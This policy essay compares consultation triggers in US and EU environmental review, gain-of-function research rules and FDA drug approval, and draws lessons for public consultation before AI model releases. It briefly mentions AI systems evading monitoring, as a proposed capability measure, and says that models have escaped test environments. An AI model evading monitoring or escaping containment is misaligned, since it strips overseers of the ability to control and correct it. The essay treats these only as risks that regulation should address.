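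Even honest scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but the first splits it into 100 tokens and the second into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second's is about 2.5. Measuring per character instead would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared dataset for the test.

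Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a flawed limit could be improved later. Kaplan suggests tracking perplexity alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A rule could combine measures in the same way and require consultation when any one of them crossed its threshold. A company that relied on reinforcement learning would then still have to consult the public when its model's overall score rose far enough, though there would also be more false alarms.

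### What experts told Oxford and the OECD

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports what experts think thresholds for AI should look like. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and researchers at Oxford and elsewhere invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average rating, 1.56. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest, −1.43, and the statement that governments alone should set them averaged −0.42.

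The survey covered four main types of threshold:

- Training compute thresholds divided participants most. They widely agreed only that compute should not by itself determine whether a risk is unacceptable.
- Capability thresholds, as the survey defined them, depend on both what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. Participants disagreed about whether crossing one should lead a company to consider pausing development. Those from the private sector were less keen to have companies notify an independent public body, at 0.5 against 1.33 for everyone else.
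- Red lines are capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Schuett and colleagues caution that there is no universally accepted definition of the term.
- Risk thresholds combine the probability and severity of harm. Participants strongly agreed, at 1.49, that a company should examine a system further before deploying it if it exceeds one, but opposed having a single threshold for unacceptable risk, at −0.67. Reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking.

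None of these types is defined as an increase over an earlier model. The first three are absolute levels, and a risk threshold need not take account of what is already available. The survey therefore gives little guidance on baselines. It is more useful on disclosure, since most participants agreed that a company should say publicly when its model crosses any threshold. Participants from the private sector tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while the others tended to favour them (0.52). Only about a fifth of participants came from the private sector, so this difference is based on few people. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the survey may have implied that thresholds were desirable, because they never directly asked participants whether they were.

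Alongside the survey, the OECD opened a six-question consultation on 26 July 2024. *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* invited comments on compute thresholds, alternatives to them, and what should happen when a system exceeds a threshold. The OECD extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October, but only 45 people took part, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey. The results were meant to inform further research, and no decision on a model or rule was pending. Anyone could respond, but the participants recommended 37 academic papers, so they were probably not very typical of the public.

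## Environmental review and its triggers

Since 1970, governments have had to decide which building projects are serious enough to require public consultation first. In the United States, officials judge how much a project would affect the environment. The European Union relies more on lists of project types, many with size thresholds. Developers and their lawyers have had decades to look for weaknesses in both systems.

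### Exclusions, assessments and statements

The National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, requires US federal agencies to study the consequences of major actions "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The action can be the government's own, such as building a dam, or a decision to fund or approve someone else's project. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the act does not mandate particular results, so an agency that has properly considered a project's environmental damage may still approve it.

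The act's text, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, sorts actions into three levels:

- A categorical exclusion covers a kind of action that normally has no significant effect, and the agency does not have to study it. Repairing the roof of a ranger station would probably belong here.
- An environmental assessment is a public document of at most 75 pages. An agency writes one when it expects no significant effect or does not know whether there will be one. The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to a full statement.
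- An environmental impact statement is the full study, for actions with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect. It can run to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting appendices.

The act requires an agency to invite public comments only at the third level. When the agency announces that it will prepare a full statement, it must ask for comments on the likely impacts, alternatives and relevant studies. At that point people can influence what the agency examines, but they have no results to criticise yet. Agencies have traditionally invited comments on the draft statement as well.

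The trigger is therefore an official's judgement about what counts as significant, and officials usually decide against a full study. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversees NEPA, estimates in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) that about 99% of reviews take one of the two shorter forms. An agency that wants to avoid a long study has a reason to find that a project will have no significant effects. For this reason, the council long required agencies to support such findings with evidence in a public assessment.

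### Two lists in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), whose current text dates from 2014, leaves less to judgement. Its first annex lists projects that always need an assessment. Some, such as nuclear power stations and crude-oil refineries, are listed whatever their size. Others are listed only if they are large enough, such as thermal power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more and pig farms with more than 3,000 places for production pigs.

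The second annex lists projects that might need an assessment, including smaller pig farms, shopping centres, ski lifts and theme parks. National authorities must decide which of them do, a step known as screening. A country can examine each case, set its own thresholds, or combine the two. For example, it could exempt farms with fewer than 500 pigs, require an assessment for every farm with more than 2,000, and examine those in between. The authority normally has 90 days to decide after receiving the information it needs. It must publish its main reasons even if it decides that a project needs no assessment, so neighbours can see why they will not be consulted.

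If a project needs an assessment, the developer writes a report that includes alternatives and a non-technical summary. The people affected then have at least 30 days to comment on it, while "all options are open" to the authority. The authority must take the comments into account and publish how it dealt with them. Affected people and environmental organisations can challenge the decision in court. If the project is likely to have significant effects in another EU country, people there also have a right to respond. The directive lets countries exempt projects that serve only defence or civil emergencies.

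### Splitting a project

A threshold gives developers a reason to divide their projects. The builder can avoid the town's hearing by putting up two smaller blocks, and a farmer could open two farms of 2,400 pigs each or build one farm in stages, with room for 2,900 pigs now and 2,900 more in a few years. The first annex covers an extension only if it meets the threshold "in itself", so neither stage would automatically require an assessment.

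The law addresses project splitting through cumulative assessment, in which the authority considers the effects of related projects together. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for setting size thresholds, including one for peat extraction, without preventing developers from avoiding them by splitting projects. The directive also requires developers to describe the whole project when an authority screens it, and its second annex covers extensions that may do significant harm. The farmer's second stage would therefore be screened, and an official could assess the two stages together.

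Cumulative assessment requires someone to decide which projects to assess together. Two sheds with the same owner on the same field are an easy case. Ten farms with ten owners along the same river are harder, since the tenth farmer may face an assessment mainly because of what the other nine have built.

The EU may soon make it easier to extend existing projects. According to the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, a proposed regulation would require an assessment of an extension only if it involved major works with risks similar to or greater than those of the original project. A farm with 10,000 pigs now needs an assessment to add 5,000 more. Under the proposal, it could perhaps add 5,000 twice without one, because each addition is only half the size of the original farm. The environmental organisation ECOS (2026) warned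 that the change could create loopholes and asked for changes to projects to be assessed cumulatively. According to the legislative tracker BILL, Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the proposal in November 2026.

### The frost bacteria

An American lawsuit from the 1980s tested environmental review on a new technology. Steven Lindow and a colleague at the University of California wanted to spray a potato field with genetically engineered bacteria that would protect the plants from frost. *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms* (Pendorf, 1985) explains that certain common bacteria make a protein that starts ice forming, and that without them many plants can survive a mild frost. Lindow removed the gene for this protein and hoped that the altered bacteria would replace the natural ones and reduce frost damage, which was costing farmers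 $1 billion to $3 billion a year.

Nobody had ever deliberately released an organism engineered in this way. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had prohibited such releases in 1976 but had allowed its director to make exceptions since 1978. Its advisory committee discussed Lindow's first application at an open meeting and postponed a decision because of environmental questions. The committee unanimously supported a revised application, and the director approved it.

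In September 1983, the Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and other opponents sued. They drew on Lindow's own papers, which suggested that the natural bacteria kill some insects, help hardy plants freeze slowly enough to survive, and may help start rainfall. If the altered bacteria replaced them, pests might multiply and the weather might change. NIH and the university replied that the altered bacteria would not spread, because they had failed to outcompete the natural ones in laboratory chambers. Pendorf thought the experiment itself was probably harmless. But if the product sold well, farmers might spray it over a whole agricultural belt, which could displace the natural bacteria even if the altered ones could not spread on their own.

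A district court stopped the experiment in May 1984. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that NIH had not given the environment the "rigorous attention" that the law demanded. It prohibited the experiment until NIH completed a proper environmental assessment, the middle of NEPA's three levels of review. The judges did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, and they lifted the lower court's ban on NIH approving any other release. They quoted a congressional report that described the danger as a "low probability, high consequence risk", which is how many people would describe the release of a frontier model.

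The lawsuit delayed the technology but did not stop it. On 14 November 1985, 18 months after the first injunction, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved small field tests of similar bacteria by a company, Advanced Genetic Sciences (EPA, 1985). Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024) reports that Lindow later got a permit too.

NEPA applied to the experiment only because NIH had approved it, and the university needed NIH's approval only because it received NIH money. Pendorf notes that no federal law at the time prohibited a privately funded release. A company could have sprayed the same bacteria on the same field without federal review, with no less risk to the neighbours.

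### Years of study and days in court

The Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,903 full impact statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2024. The median time from announcement to final statement was 3.6 years for those finished in 2019 and 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. Some took much longer, including 15 that took between 13 and 14 years. Assessments are quicker, and those the Department of Transportation began and completed between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average.

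These figures overstate the work involved, because they include delays that occur when an applicant changes the plan or the money runs out. The Center for Progressive Reform, which criticizes efforts to weaken NEPA, concludes that environmental review is rarely the main reason a project is late. This seems plausible for a motorway that also needs land, funding and local permits. It would be less reassuring for a finished AI model, because review might be the only thing delaying its release.

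Lawsuits can add more time. ACORE's *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, from a renewable energy trade group, notes that the Justice Department has called NEPA the country's most frequently litigated environmental statute. It also cites a Stanford analysis of 355 transport and energy projects that required full statements. Opponents took 28% of those projects to court. Even a developer who is never sued may have to plan for a lawsuit, and agencies write longer statements to protect themselves.

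Faster environmental reviews may not prevent lawsuits. The R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face litigation as other agencies. Hasty studies could be easier to attack in court. But the Forest Service also makes decisions about logging, which attract opponents however long the study takes, so the comparison is weak evidence that speed causes lawsuits.

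The benefits are much harder to measure. Nobody can easily count the harmful projects that developers never proposed because they expected a review, or the plans that agencies improved after reading the comments. In the frost case, the court made NIH look at a risk more carefully, but that does not show whether the closer look prevented any harm. So while there is fairly good evidence of how long full statements take, the evidence on whether they are worth the wait is rather poor.

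### American reforms from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Congress gave agencies two years to finish a full statement and one year to finish an assessment, although an agency can extend either deadline in consultation with the applicant. If an agency misses its deadline, the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new one, normally no more than 90 days away. In 2024, agencies finished 41% of full statements within two years, compared with 24% in 2019. Much of that improvement came before the deadlines existed, and the Council on Environmental Quality considered it too early to measure their effect.

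In February 2025, the council withdrew the central regulations that had told all agencies how to apply NEPA since 1978. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order they were based on, and the council concluded that without it, it had no authority to bind other agencies. It gave the public 30 days to comment and received about 108,000 submissions. Some 90,000 were form letters, and about 457 were unique comments. The withdrawal took effect 15 days after the comment period closed, but the council did not publish its reasoned response to the comments until January 2026, when it confirmed the withdrawal without changes. By then the withdrawal had been in effect for about nine months, so the response came too late for the process to count as consultation.

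The Supreme Court narrowed NEPA further on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Opponents of a planned crude-oil railway in Utah wanted the responsible agency to study the additional drilling and refining that the railway would make possible. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) reports that courts must give agencies substantial deference and that agencies need not assess separate projects to which the proposed one might lead. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that an agency's mistake does not always invalidate its approval. A Cato Institute article, also called *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, observes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge. Opponents of projects have won only in lower courts,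 which now have less scope to rule for them.

The agencies then rewrote their own procedures. The versions that seven of them published in July 2025 generally limited opportunities to comment and made publishing a draft statement optional, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. In September, CEQ advised agencies that NEPA does not require them to analyse other projects "separate in time, or separate in place", according to the program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but an agency that follows it could do very little cumulative assessment.

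In 2026, an American's chance to comment under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) depends on which agency is in charge. Bracewell's *Another Big Week for NEPA* reports that the federal energy regulator allows 45 days for comments on draft environmental impact statements. Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior trims environmental reviews to speed project development* notes that the Interior Department still asks for comments on full impact statements. Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations* reports that other agencies have kept only what the act requires. NEPA's main trigger has not changed since 1970, but meeting it now gives the public less chance to comment than it did two years ago. Important consultation rights should therefore be in the statute, because a later government can easily remove them from regulations.

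### What could carry over to AI

A consultation rule for AI could use two lists, as the EU does. The first might include any release of open weights for a model that can guide a novice towards a biological weapon. The second might include new frontier models and the removal of important safeguards, which officials would screen case by case. With the first list, companies would know in advance which releases required consultation. Screening would help with dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to list.

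Officials would have to publish their screening decisions with reasons, including decisions not to consult. Otherwise they could exempt every release from consultation, and nobody would know which risks they had considered. Ninety days would be too long to screen a model that is nearly ready to launch, but officials could probably decide much faster if the developer gave them its test results.

Environmental review's cumulative rules work well for AI releases too. One such rule would measure each increase in capability from a baseline that moves only after a consultation, so that small increases add up. Officials should avoid the test in the EU's proposed regulation, which compares each extension with the original project and never adds the extensions together.

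NEPA also lets an agency prepare one broad study of a programme and rely on it for related decisions. For the first five years, the agency need not review the analysis again unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. A similar rule would be useful for AI, letting one consultation cover a class of models, but five years is far too long, since a study from 2021 would predate ChatGPT. The consultation could remain valid for perhaps a year, and lapse sooner if testers discovered a new danger.

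The duty to consult should apply to the release itself, just as the EU's environmental review duty applies to both private and public projects. NEPA applies only when there is a federal action. That limit would be a serious flaw in an AI rule, because no US law requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. The frost case had the same gap, since the university was subject to review but a privately funded company was not.

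An AI rule would also have to cover harm that third parties do with a model. After *Seven County*, an agency can approve a railway without studying the oil wells it might encourage. A similar limit for AI would exclude most of the harms people fear from a release, such as cyberattacks, because third parties usually carry them out.

Environmental assessment is least helpful as a model for deciding what to study and whom to ask. A power station's planners know its location and heat output before they build it, and assessors can sample the river and count the birds. An AI model has no comparable site to inspect, its developer may not know what it can do until after training it, and the harm depends on what millions of users try.

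For the same reason, no particular neighbourhood is affected. The EU directive suggests posting notices "within a certain radius" of a project and advertising in local newspapers, but a frontier model's effects are not centred on one place. The frost bacteria came closest to this problem because they might have spread, but they would have started in one potato field, and officials knew whose farms were next to it. Most of the people whom a model might harm would not know that a decision in San Francisco concerned them. An AI rule would need another way to reach them, such as a citizens' assembly or organisations with a right to comment on their behalf.

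## Gain-of-function research and its triggers

Governments have worried more about experiments that give an organism a new ability than about those that remove one, as Steven Lindow's did with frost bacteria. The rules for experiments that add abilities come closer than any others to a trigger based on capability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a gain of function is any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. These mutations often occur naturally, and biologists also make them on purpose, usually without endangering anyone. In policy debates, gain-of-function research means the small part of this work that could make a germ more dangerous, for example by helping it spread.

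While an official who screens a pig farm looks mainly at its size, one who screens a gain-of-function experiment has to ask what the microbe will be able to do afterwards that it can't do now, using the unaltered microbe as the baseline. Officials applying a rule on AI capability would have to ask nearly the same question.

### Major actions and the fifteen-day notice

In February 1975, soon after biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss which of the new experiments were safe. The following year, NIH issued guidelines on this joined, or recombinant, DNA. An institution that takes NIH money has to follow the guidelines in all its research, including projects that NIH doesn't fund.

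Under the guidelines, a "major action" is an experiment that needs the approval of NIH's director. The only kind that now qualifies is deliberately making a microbe resistant to a drug when this could make a disease harder to control (NIH, 2019). The current clause covers microbes not known to acquire the resistance naturally, according to a summary by Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU, 2026).

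The researcher sends NIH a proposal that explains why the benefits outweigh the risks and whether a safer experiment would work instead. NIH publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone can comment for 15 days. The NIH director then decides whether to approve the experiment and sets any special conditions. A biosafety committee at the researcher's institution must also approve it. NIH's outline of these steps includes no duty to answer the comments, so the procedure may fall a little short of a full public consultation.

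An experiment doesn't count as a major action if published research shows that the microbe already resists useful doses of the drug outside a laboratory. This limits the trigger to new dangers, and a researcher who claims a danger isn't new has to cite evidence. Once the director has approved an experiment, NIH can clear an equivalent one without another comment period if the methods are substantially the same and no relevant information has emerged since.

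The public has also had a say in setting the trigger. Before NIH revised the criteria for major actions in 2012, it invited comments and discussed them at a public consultation.

Until 2019, a proposal also went to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had discussed Lindow's potato field at an open meeting. The older version of the clause, which UTHealth in Texas has kept online, made the committee's review compulsory. NIH lists five committee discussions of such experiments between 2007 and 2015, all about two groups of bacteria. So the trigger rarely applied, and the committee discussed some proposals more than once.

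In April 2019, NIH removed the committee's role in biosafety and renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, with a broader brief to discuss new biotechnologies (NIH, 2019). Some of the 43 commenters had asked NIH to keep an open forum for major actions. A few argued that the guidelines protected the committee's functions better than a charter would. NIH replied that such functions normally belong in charters. For major actions, NIH kept the 15-day notice but made the open meeting optional. It would now consult experts "as needed" and hold a public discussion "if necessary".

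### From bird flu to the 2017 framework

The definition of a major action was precise, but it did not cover the experiments that started the modern dispute. In 2011, two research teams funded by NIH reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. People seldom catch this virus, and nearly always from an animal, but at the time it killed an estimated 60% of known patients. The teams wanted to learn how a pandemic might begin. Critics feared a laboratory accident, or that somebody would use the published results as instructions. The experiments were not about drug resistance, so NIH did not have to publish the proposals for comment, and most people first heard of the work when it was finished.

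In October 2014, after a series of unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make these viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought were affected. The Congressional Research Service, whose analysts work for Congress, later tried to establish which projects had stopped but could not be certain, so ordinary citizens have little chance of finding out which projects met a trigger.

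The government used the pause to hold something close to a public consultation on a class of research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, took comments at open meetings, and the National Academies held two public symposia. NIH also commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. In May 2016, the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

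Some researchers argued that no study could reliably show whether the risks of gain-of-function research outweighed the benefits, because data on laboratory accidents are scarce and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Others replied that analysts in many fields work with incomplete data. Better data would not resolve the differences in risk tolerance. These depend on values, which is a reason to ask the public. Yet in 2025 the Congressional Research Service still described public engagement with this research as limited.

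The White House told agencies in January 2017 what a review of such projects should include. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a review framework, and the pause ended after more than three years. Under the framework, HHS would review a project before funding it if the work was likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. No other agency set up such a process.

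### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024, the government published a broader policy that covered two categories of research and required department-level review for the more dangerous one. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

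Officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical reason. Officials released the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the 2025 suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

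The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and that could also seriously harm society. If such an outcome is only a possibility, a single independent body reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency that would fund it. Earlier policies relied on lists, but this one covers any biological agent.

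Some scientists think the new definition is far too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned it would impede the country's response to infectious disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice. That depends largely on guidance that agencies were supposed to issue by mid-November. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the suspended projects as paused until NIH had set its own requirements.

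The ban applies only to federal funding. Gryphon estimated in 2023 that private organisations did about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. The policy requires institutions that receive federal funding for life sciences to check all their research in that field, but only encourages companies without such funding to do the same.

The public may also lose the 15-day notice. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a biosafety policy to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines. The draft has no category of major actions and no comment period for individual experiments. NIH's table of the most significant changes (2026) does not include this one. This may be partly because drug resistance is among the seven outcomes in the July policy, so the most dangerous of these experiments would lose federal funding anyway. Local biosafety committees would have to include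 two outsiders and post their minutes and accident reports online. People would therefore learn more about what laboratories had done but have less opportunity to object beforehand.

### The researcher's own forecast

Rules on gain-of-function research depend on what someone expects an experiment to produce, because a microbe cannot be tested before it exists. The person who knows most about the experiment is usually the researcher proposing it. Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher must state in writing whether a project meets the definition. An outcome counts as a potential one if experts in the field would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

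Even when forecasts are honest, experiments that each pose a small risk can go unreviewed and together pose a large one. Suppose 100 laboratories each plan an experiment with a 2% chance of producing a dangerous microbe. If experts regard 2% as highly unlikely, none of the experiments needs a review, yet there is about an 87% chance that at least one will produce such a microbe.

Researchers also have a reason to answer dishonestly, since a "yes" brings months of paperwork and possibly a refusal. As a partial safeguard, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and a researcher who deliberately gives a false one can lose federal funding for up to five years. The same penalty can apply to a researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result, so cautious researchers may report almost everything.

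If an experiment turns out to meet the definition, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The microbe may already exist by then, but the institution and the agency will know about it.

A project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows that experts can disagree about whether research meets a trigger even when they have the results. With NIH funding, researchers there combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and found that the modified virus could infect human cells. Some critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered the work. Others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the experiment had not enhanced its transmissibility. NIH reportedly decided that the project met neither the criteria of the pause nor those of the 2017 framework. Both sides knew what the modified virus could do, but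 they disagreed about whether this was an increase, partly because they disagreed about the baseline.

### Reviews behind closed doors

HHS did not publish its deliberations under the 2017 framework or name the reviewers. The reviewers approved bird-flu projects at the two laboratories behind the 2011 experiments, and the public learned of the approvals from a report in the journal Science in February 2019. Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, objected in The Washington Post that the government was funding work that could start a pandemic without explaining why. Some confidentiality may be reasonable, because grant proposals contain unpublished ideas that rivals could use, and in this field the details may also be dangerous. Neither reason justifies withholding the reviewers' names or a general explanation of their decision.

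Only three projects are publicly known to have reached review in the framework's first five years or so. Dangerous projects may have been rare, as the advisory board had concluded in 2016, or researchers and NIH staff may have referred too few. Outsiders could not tell which, because nobody published the cases that staff had decided not to refer or the reasons for those decisions.

The 2026 policy is somewhat more open. The review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. But the public cannot comment on a project before the body makes its recommendation. Allowing such comment seems possible, since NIH has described risky experiments in the Federal Register and asked for comments on them when considering major actions.

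### Testing the model instead of predicting it

Making a dangerous microbe creates the danger, so officials have to decide before the experiment whether to allow it. An AI developer, by contrast, can train and test a model before deciding whether to release it. This is a great advantage for a consultation rule, because the trigger can depend on what the model has been shown to do. Testing before release does not remove all the danger, since models have already escaped from test environments and tests can miss abilities.

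The wording of the 2026 policy is a useful starting point for AI. The main condition would be that a model "achieves" a given capability, which testers could check before release. "Seeks" would apply to a company that set out to build, say, a model for cyberattacks. Consultation could then start before training, because the company would already know its intention. "Has a substantial risk of achieving" is the weakest basis for a compulsory consultation, because developers can forecast a model's general strength much better than its particular abilities. Officials could still use a forecast to decide when to start preparing.

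A duty to report unexpected results would also be easy to apply to AI. A developer whose tests revealed an unexpected dangerous ability would have to suspend any planned release and tell officials within 24 hours. Officials could then decide whether to consult the public, and publish their reasons either way. Requiring the developer to stop all work on the model, as a biologist must stop an experiment, would often be a mistake, because the developer may need to study the model to make it safe.

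The exception for existing drug resistance would help set the baseline. Under a similar exception, a company that wanted to skip consultation because a rival's model already had the same ability would have to cite published evidence. NIH's rule on equivalent experiments could likewise exempt later models with equivalent abilities and safeguards, which would exclude an open-weight copy of a closed model.

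Defining what a rule covers is still the hardest part. The definition of major actions was clear but missed the bird-flu experiments, while the broad approach of 2025 and 2026 covered tuberculosis research that few people feared would start a pandemic. Officials would probably need to be able to add quickly to an AI rule that listed a few dangerous abilities, or to publish exemptions quickly if the rule were broad.

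A 15-day comment period is also more realistic for AI than an environmental study that takes months or years. If the period had begun with OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, it would have delayed the public launch by only two days, plus the time officials took to read the comments. Reading could account for most of the delay, since a notice about the next frontier model could easily attract hundreds of thousands of replies, while one about resistant bacteria interests mainly specialists.

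## Drug trials, drug approval and their triggers

Like an AI developer, a drug company can test its product before selling it. But tests on cells and animals can't fully show what a drug does to people, so the company must also test it on people. US law lets the company give a new drug to a few people, then a few hundred, then a few thousand. The company can sell the drug only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

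In 1937, S.E. Massengill Co. sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI. Since 1962, companies have also had to show that their drugs work, a requirement introduced after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the US.

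### From twenty volunteers to the public

The figures in the table come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | Usual length | What the company learns | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Several months | Which doses people tolerate, and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety, and how to design a larger trial | About 33% |
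| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps, and less common side effects | 25–30% |
| Phase 4 | Several thousand patients, after approval | Varies | Rare or slow side effects | |

At these rates, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

A drug company needs the FDA's permission twice. Before phase 1, it sends the FDA its animal data and trial plan, and the agency has 30 days to review them. Before selling the drug, it must submit full reports of the studies testing whether the drug is safe and effective. Between these two points, the FDA can halt a trial that exposes people to unreasonable risk, but it rarely does.

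Testing a drug on a small group first limits the damage if it turns out to be dangerous, but small trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of producing a case. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval, and patients can report side effects online.

People outside the company and the FDA have a say at several points. Volunteers can refuse to take part, which gives them more power than any consultation would. An institutional review board must approve each trial, and at least one of its members must have no other tie to the institution. The FDA may also hold a public meeting before it decides whether to approve the drug.

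### A trigger based on novelty

Since 2007, the law has required the FDA to refer any drug with no previously approved active ingredient to an advisory committee before approving it, or to summarise its reasons for not doing so in the letter announcing its decision (U.S. Code, 2020).

This trigger is easy to apply because officials only have to look up which ingredients the FDA has approved. The baseline covers every company's drugs, so a company that copies a rival's approved ingredient doesn't meet the trigger. But novelty is a rough proxy for danger, since a mild new antacid meets the trigger and a risky new use of an approved ingredient doesn't.

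An advisory committee consists mostly of outside medical and scientific experts, with some representatives of patients, consumers and industry. The law requires its meetings to be open except in unusual circumstances, and the public sometimes learns of trial results there that would otherwise stay confidential. During the open public hearing, patients, relatives, doctors and campaigners can speak, usually for a few minutes each. The committee then discusses the drug and normally votes. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, and the novelty rule doesn't require it to answer the speakers.

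The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of drug committees between 2010 and 2021. The agency's actions matched 88% of the votes. It eventually approved 97% of the new drugs that committees had supported and a third of those they had opposed. Many of the opposed drugs were approved years later, when there may have been new evidence. The high agreement doesn't prove that committees influence the FDA, since the advisers may have predicted what it was going to do.

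The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The duty to give reasons evidently did not prevent the decline. The FDA gives those reasons when it approves the drug, which is too late for anyone to ask for a meeting.

Some people might object only to delay a competitor. Another part of the same law addresses this problem in petitions against certain drug applications, mainly for generics. Petitioners must disclose who is paying them and include the unfavourable evidence they know of. The FDA has 150 days to decide, and can reject a petition that raises no valid issue and is mainly meant to cause delay. An AI consultation could require similar disclosures from anyone who submits technical evidence.

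### Nine months without a meeting

In 2025, the FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings and went against three of the votes, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, which cites the investment bank Jefferies. Between 2020 and 2024, it went against 16% of votes. The increase may be partly chance, because even at the old rate, three or more disagreements in seven votes would happen about 9% of the time.

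The lack of meetings is more worrying. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs because they were redundant and took a lot of work. He later appeared to back down, then resigned in November. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* reports that no committee discussed a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when one considered two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. In the summer of 2025, the FDA also tried "expert panels" on antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone therapy for the menopause, which critics found one-sided.

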